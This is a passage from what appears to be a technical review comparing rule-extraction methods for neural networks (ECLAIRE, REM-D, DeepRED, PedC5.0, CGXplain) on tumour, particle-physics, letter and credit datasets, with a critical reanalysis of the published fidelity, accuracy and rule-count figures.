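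A further control would run ECLAIRE with the trained network's predictions but take the activations from an untrained network of the same shape. Neurons with random weights also combine several inputs, and some of those combinations could make XOR easier for a tree to learn. If fidelity stayed near 91%, the benefit would come from having many combinations of inputs to split on. If fidelity fell towards 53%, the benefit would depend on what the hidden layers had learned.

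## Results on letters, tumours and particle data

On XOR, ECLAIRE's rules were 38 points more faithful to the network than PedC5.0's. On real datasets the lead is two points at most, and on one of them ECLAIRE loses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in 2021, with five real tasks:

| Task | What the network predicts | Examples | Inputs | Hidden layers | Network's accuracy |
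|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-ER | Whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors | 1,980 | 1,000 | 128, 16 | 97.9% |
| MB-HIST | Which of two tissue types a breast tumour has | 1,695 | 1,004 | 128, 16 | 91.2% |
| MAGIC | Whether a telescope signal is a gamma ray or background | 19,020 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 | 86.3% |
| MiniBooNE | Whether a detector event is an electron neutrino or background | 130,065 | 50 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 97.9% (probably a misprint) |
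| Letters | Which of 26 capital letters an image shows | 20,000 | 16 | 128, 64 | 95% |

Both tumour tasks come from METABRIC, a dataset of breast cancer patients, and their inputs are levels of gene activity. The inputs for Letters are 16 statistics of each image instead of its pixels. The group stopped any run that took longer than six hours and averaged the results over five folds. In the next table, DeepRED is the version with C5.0, and ECLAIRE* is the variant that also learns rules directly from the inputs.

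| Task | Method | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-ER | PedC5.0 | 93.0 ± 1.2 | 92.7 | 22 | 21 |
| | DeepRED | 92.3 ± 2.4 | 92.0 | 4,141 | 329 |
| | REM-D | 92.3 ± 2.1 | 91.9 | 1,573 | 155 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 94.1 | 48 | 61 |
| MB-HIST | PedC5.0 | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 87.9 | 13 | 17 |
| | DeepRED | 89.3 ± 4.6 | 88.9 | 599 | 523 |
| | REM-D | 89.4 ± 2.7 | 89.4 | 71 | 129 |
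| | ECLAIRE | 89.4 ± 1.8 | 88.9 | 30 | 54 |
| MAGIC | PedC5.0 | 85.4 ± 2.5 | 82.8 | 58 | 3 |
| | DeepRED | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 78.7 | 5,143 | 708 |
| | REM-D | 81.1 ± 1.7 | 78.6 | 3,617 | 356 |
| | ECLAIRE | 87.4 ± 1.2 | 84.6 | 396 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | PedC5.0 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 91.5 | 151 | 87 |
| | DeepRED | 86.4 ± 2.4 | 84.2 | 263 | 3,983 |
| | REM-D | 87.3 ± 2.1 | 85.2 | 1,183 | 2,981 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 91.4 | 1,485 | 2,931 |
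| Letters | PedC5.0 | 60.3 ± 3.4 | 60.8 | 468 | 5 |
| | DeepRED | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 4.1 | 16,203 | 2,849 |
| | REM-D | 4.0 ± 0.4 | 4.2 | 13,144 | 1,577 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7 ± 4.3 | 55.7 | 1,219 | 473 |
| | ECLAIRE* | 64.7 ± 2.7 | 64.9 | 1,842 | 488 |

### ECLAIRE against the term-wise methods

ECLAIRE was more faithful than REM-D on four tasks and tied with it on MB-HIST. Its lead was 2.4 points on MB-ER, 6.3 on MAGIC, 7.3 on MiniBooNE and 51.7 on Letters. The three largest leads come from the three largest datasets, where REM-D could finish in six hours only with very coarse trees. Those leads show how the methods compare within that limit, and REM-D might do better with more time. MB-ER is the fairest test of the two kinds of substitution because both methods used the same minimum split size there, but ECLAIRE's lead on that task is only slightly larger than REM-D's standard deviation across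 the folds.

ECLAIRE also saves less computation than Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest when they write that it uses "orders of magnitude less resources" than earlier methods. On the real tasks, it was two to six times as fast as REM-D, except on MiniBooNE, where the two took almost the same time. ECLAIRE also ran on up to six threads. On MB-ER, it needed more memory than REM-D.

REM-D never clearly beat PedC5.0 on real data. It was 0.1 points more faithful on MB-HIST but less faithful on the other four tasks, by 0.7 points on MB-ER and by much more on the other three. The results for DeepRED were almost the same. Term-wise substitution took far more time than PedC5.0 and usually produced far more rules, but it didn't describe any of these networks noticeably better.

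### The lead over PedC5.0

ECLAIRE was more faithful to the network than PedC5.0 by 1.7 percentage points on MB-ER, 0.1 on MB-HIST, 2.0 on MAGIC and 0.5 on MiniBooNE. A test fold of MB-HIST has 339 patients, so 0.1 points is about a third of a patient. On MiniBooNE, 0.5 points is about 130 of the 26,013 events in a test fold, and for that gain ECLAIRE needed ten times as many rules as PedC5.0 and took 34 times as long. The trade-off was better on MAGIC, though ECLAIRE still had seven times as many rules and took 22 times as long.

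Most of these leads are no larger than the variation between folds. Both methods used the same folds, so comparing them fold by fold would show whether ECLAIRE won consistently, but the group published only the averages. The lead on MB-ER is the most convincing because ECLAIRE's fidelity hardly changed from fold to fold.

PedC5.0 probably could not have matched ECLAIRE by growing a larger tree. The group tried minimum split sizes from 5 to 50 on MAGIC and MiniBooNE, and 15 gave PedC5.0 its best results on both. So ECLAIRE's extra rules must have contributed something that a single larger tree did not. As on XOR, that could be information from the hidden layers or just the benefit of voting.

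On MAGIC, ECLAIRE's rules and the network disagreed on 12.6% of the examples. MAGIC has two classes, so exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The rules' accuracy of 84.6% and the network's of 86.3% imply that only the network was right on about 7.2% of all examples, and only the rules on about 5.5%. The network was therefore right in only 57% of the disagreements. Many of the disagreements were probably on signals that are hard to classify.

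ECLAIRE's results as a classifier in its own right are similarly mixed. Compared with C5.0 trained directly on the true classes, without a network, its rules were 3 points more accurate on both MB-ER and MAGIC, slightly less accurate on MB-HIST and MiniBooNE, and 7.4 points less accurate on Letters.

### Letters with a different tree learner

ECLAIRE lost to PedC5.0 on Letters by 4.6 points, probably in part because each intermediate rule covers so few examples when there are 26 classes. But PedC5.0's own fidelity was only 60.3%, and C5.0 trained on the true letters was only 63.1% accurate, well below what other tree learners had achieved on this dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with CART in place of C5.0. PedCART is PedC5.0 with the new learner:

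| Method with CART | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedCART | 85.2 ± 0.5 | 86.3 | 1,094 | 2 |
| DeepRED | 9.0 ± 1.0 | 8.9 | 66 | 3,901 |
| REM-D | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 11.1 | 8,836 | 1,851 |
| ECLAIRE | 85.3 ± 0.7 | 85.9 | 3,706 | 100 |
| ECLAIRE* | 88.8 ± 0.4 | 89.8 | 4,800 | 108 |

Changing the learner raised the pedagogical baseline's fidelity by 25 points, far more than the hidden layers added on any real task. The group does not explain why C5.0 did so badly. One possible cause is that winnowing discarded useful inputs here as well as on XOR.

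The group reports that ECLAIRE was more faithful than PedCART, but only by 0.1 points and with more than three times as many rules. ECLAIRE* led by 3.6 points, the largest gain on any of these tasks over a pedagogical baseline with a competent learner. However, it produced 4,800 rules of about 12 terms each, too many to read in full. REM-D and DeepRED remained close to guessing.

### The histology task

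On MB-HIST, a rule that always names the more common type of tumour would be 91.3% accurate, which is better than every rule set in the comparison and slightly better than the network. The network's accuracy is low partly because the researchers chose to weight the classes during training. Giving more weight to the rare type helps a network find those tumours but causes more false alarms among the common ones.

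Fidelity is not much more informative on this task. The constant rule is wrong on 8.7% of the tumours and the network on 8.8%, so they can disagree on at most 17.5%. The constant rule would therefore have a fidelity of at least 82.5%, compared with 89.3% or 89.4% for the four extraction methods.

The AUC is a better guide because always naming the same type gives only 50%:

| | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Network |
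|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on MB-HIST (%) | 72.5 ± 4.5 | 73.6 ± 9.5 | 74.5 ± 6.6 | 77.4 ± 3.7 | 88.4 ± 3.0 |

ECLAIRE has the highest AUC of the extraction methods, but it is 11 points below the network's. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each test fold contains only about 29 tumours of the rare type. The AUC compares the rules with the true classes, not with the network's predictions, so ECLAIRE's higher AUC does not imply higher fidelity, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues interpret it that way.

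### REM-D's own tests and the size of its rule sets

Shams and colleagues had already tested REM-D on the two tumour tasks when they introduced it in 2021. The later comparison gave similar fidelity and accuracy but very different rule counts:

| Task | Experiment | Fidelity | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-ER | REM-D's introduction | 92.6% | 92.1% | 103 (median) |
| MB-ER | Comparison with ECLAIRE | 92.3% | 91.9% | 1,573 (mean) |
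| MB-HIST | REM-D's introduction | 88.4% | 88.6% | 137 (median) |
| MB-HIST | Comparison with ECLAIRE | 89.4% | 89.4% | 71 (mean) |

The experiments used different networks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say they followed the original training process exactly, but they trained for 150 passes through the data, whereas Shams and colleagues trained for 50. The two groups also used different minimum sizes on MB-HIST.

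On MB-ER, however, most of the difference may come from using a mean instead of a median, since a single fold produced most of the rules in the later comparison. If the other four folds had equally many rules, the published mean and standard deviation would imply about 105 rules in each of them and about 7,440 in the fifth. The figure of 105 is close to the earlier median of 103.

The same calculation changes the comparison with ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that ECLAIRE extracted up to 32 times fewer rules than REM-D on MB-ER, but in a typical fold the ratio may have been closer to two. On MAGIC, the calculation gives about 240 rules in four of REM-D's folds and about 17,100 in the fifth, so REM-D may usually have produced fewer rules than ECLAIRE's 396. ECLAIRE's advantage in size is that it avoids the occasional enormous rule set, which matters when users can't tell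 in advance whether their data will produce one.

Shams and colleagues also checked whether the rules for MB-HIST made biological sense. The gene that appeared most often was CDH1, which earlier research had found to be less active in lobular tumours, the rarer type. Of the rules that tested CDH1, nearly 80% of those for lobular tumours set an upper limit on its activity, and all of those for the other type set a lower limit. This agreement is reassuring, but the researchers had added CDH1 to the inputs because of those earlier findings, so it is not a discovery. It also does not show that the network uses CDH1 in the same way as the rules.

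### Tuning on test data and a probable misprint

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose μ by its results on the test data. This gave ECLAIRE an advantage over REM-D on the tumour tasks, where it had 14 settings to choose from and REM-D had three. The advantage was probably small. If chance alone gave the average fidelity of equally good settings a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 14 settings would look about 0.85 points better than it really is, and the best of three about 0.42 points better. This effect could therefore account for a few tenths of a point of ECLAIRE's lead, but not for its six-point lead on MAGIC, where REM-D had more settings. PedC5.0 also had 14 settings on the tumour tasks, which makes its comparison with ECLAIRE fairer.

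The group also used test performance to select the networks, so their accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic. The 97.9% reported for the MiniBooNE network cannot be correct. Rules with a fidelity of 94.6% to such a network would be at least 97.9 − 5.4 = 92.5% accurate, but the published figure for ECLAIRE is 91.4%. PedC5.0's figures are inconsistent with the network's in the same way. The MB-ER network has the same accuracy and the same standard deviation of 0.3 points, so someone probably copied its result into the wrong place. If ECLAIRE's figures are right, the MiniBooNE network was at most 96.8% accurate. The misprint does not affect the comparison between methods, but it exaggerates how much accuracy a user would lose by replacing the network with rules.

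### DeepRED on letters and MNIST

The original DeepRED, which uses C4.5, has much less evidence from real data. In 2016, Zilke and colleagues tested it on only two real tasks, letters and MNIST. They reduced both to two classes, so their results on letters are not comparable with those above. The letters network was 97.3% accurate on 438 test examples, and the MNIST network was 98.8% accurate on 2,195. DeepRED completed most of its runs on letters but only four on MNIST.

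Zilke and colleagues show the fidelity for these two tasks only in plots, without exact values. The tasks on which they report that DeepRED beat their baseline, artif-I and parity, are both constructed.

They also don't report how common each class was, which makes high fidelity hard to interpret. In the MNIST task, which separates the digit 1 from all others, always answering "not a 1" would be correct on 90% of images if the ten digits were equally common. A fidelity near 90% would therefore not show that DeepRED had found useful rules.

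### CGXplain's shorter rule sets

Hemker and colleagues tested CGX in 2023 on XOR, MAGIC, the two tumour tasks and FICO. FICO contains 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, and the task is to predict whether the applicant will repay within two years.

| Task | Method | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | ECLAIRE | 87.4 ± 1.2 | 84.6 | 392 | 1,513 |
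| | CGX-ped | 90.4 ± 1.7 | 80.6 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| | CGX-dec | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 84.4 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| MB-ER | ECLAIRE | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 94.1 | 48 | 138 |
| | CGX-ped | 93.7 ± 1.1 | 92.0 | 4.2 | 17.0 |
| | CGX-dec | 94.7 ± 0.9 | 92.4 | 5.9 | 21.8 |
| MB-HIST | ECLAIRE | 89.4 ± 1.8 | 88.9 | 30 | 75 |
| | CGX-ped | 89.1 ± 3.6 | 89.4 | 5.2 | 27.8 |
| | CGX-dec | 89.6 ± 3.6 | 90.2 | 6.8 | 32.2 |
| FICO | ECLAIRE | 66.5 ± 2.5 | 84.9 | 161 | 298 |
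| | CGX-ped | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 70.5 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| | CGX-dec | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 71.4 | 5.1 | 13.4 |

The reduction in size is the clearest result. A person can read six rules with 22 terms, and on MB-ER such a rule set was as faithful on average as ECLAIRE's 48 rules. Hemker and colleagues report a reduction of more than 80% in the number of terms, which holds on every task except MB-HIST, where it is 57%. They do not give running times, so it is unknown how much computation is needed to produce these short rule sets.

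CGX's advantage in fidelity is less certain. As on XOR, nearly all the figures for ECLAIRE and PedC5.0 match those from 2021, so they probably come from networks other than those CGX was applied to, although Hemker and colleagues describe running ECLAIRE themselves. Their networks had the same layers as the earlier ones, but they also tuned dropout and L2 regularisation, which discourage a network from fitting details of its training data. Such networks may be easier to describe with a few rules.

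One result on MAGIC supports this suspicion. Column generation trained on the true classes, with no access to the network, agreed with the network on 85.7% of test examples. PedC5.0, trained on its network's predictions, reached only 85.4%. RIPPER, another learner that ignored the hidden layers, had a fidelity of 91.9%, higher than CGX-dec's. Either C5.0 is a poor learner for this task or the newer networks are easier to imitate.

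Several figures also look like errors:

- On FICO, ECLAIRE's rules supposedly reach 84.9% accuracy, while the network is only just over 70% accurate and CGX about 71%. The fidelity and accuracy of ECLAIRE are probably swapped, and so are PedC5.0's. ECLAIRE's fidelity would then be 84.9%, and CGX-dec's lead would shrink from 26 points to 7.5.
- On MAGIC, CGX-dec has 2.4 more rules than CGX-ped but the same number of terms. This is impossible if it keeps CGX-ped's rules and adds new ones, since every new rule needs at least one term.
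- PedC5.0's fidelity on MB-ER is 89.3%, but it was 93.0% in 2021. The lower figure matches its fidelity on MB-HIST.

The comparison between CGX-ped and CGX-dec avoids these problems, except for the number of terms on MAGIC. Both use the same learner and the same networks, but only CGX-dec uses the hidden layers. Using them raised fidelity by 1.1 points on MAGIC, 1.0 on MB-ER, 0.5 on MB-HIST and 1.3 on FICO. These gains are about as large as ECLAIRE's over PedC5.0 on the two-class tasks, even though the learners differ. On real data with two classes, the hidden layers therefore seem to add between zero and two points of fidelity.

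Hemker and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers help more on harder tasks. In their experiments, the gain was zero on XOR, where the network is very accurate, and largest on FICO, where it is least accurate. If the networks for the two tumour tasks were about as accurate as those from 2021, these tasks do not fit the pattern, because CGX-dec gained more on the easier one. Five tasks are too few to establish a trend when the differences are this small.

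### Independent tests and methods from 2025 and 2026

The groups behind REM-D, ECLAIRE and CGX share members, so tests by other researchers are particularly useful. Two such tests are the 2022 comparison of DEXiRE with ECLAIRE and *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), but both introduce rival methods, so neither is neutral.

*xDNN(ASP)* describes networks with rules in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and compares its method with ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED on five network designs. The task appears to be XOR with ten inputs, because the paper cites ECLAIRE's published XOR accuracy of 91.8%. The paper's own rules were 94% accurate on their two best designs, each with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The difference of about two points means little because ECLAIRE's result came from a network with three hidden layers.

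On one of the designs with 128 neurons, ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate in one fold and only about 65% accurate in another. In the 2021 experiment, which had five folds, a mean of 91.8% and a standard deviation of 2.6 points, no fold could have been below about 86.6%. The small variation that ECLAIRE showed in 2021 therefore does not carry over to every network. One possible reason for the larger variation is that ECLAIRE had only one hidden layer to draw on, so rules from other layers could not outvote a bad set. Different settings for C5.0 could also be responsible.

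Some other rule extraction methods from 2025 and 2026 do not fit trees from layer to layer. *NEUROLOGIC* starts from activation patterns, and *Bern2Edge* (2026) derives candidate rules from the shapes of the activation functions that the network learns during training. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) adds a layer that rounds each input to one of a fixed number of values, so every possible threshold is known in advance. It then builds each rule by repeatedly adding the threshold that raises fidelity most.

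*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, December 2025) applied the same approach to image networks based on VGG-16, a large convolutional network. The rules test pixels and the class probabilities of small image patches. The rule sets are large even for MNIST, and the results come from a single run. An image that matches no rule counts as agreement with the network, which raises the measured fidelity.

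*NEUROLOGIC* argues that DeepRED, ECLAIRE and CGXplain typically work only on very small networks because the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. ECLAIRE runs in polynomial time, but the experiments so far have indeed used only very small networks. The largest in the 2021 comparison, those for the tumour tasks, have about 130,000 weights, nearly all of which connect the roughly 1,000 inputs to the first hidden layer.
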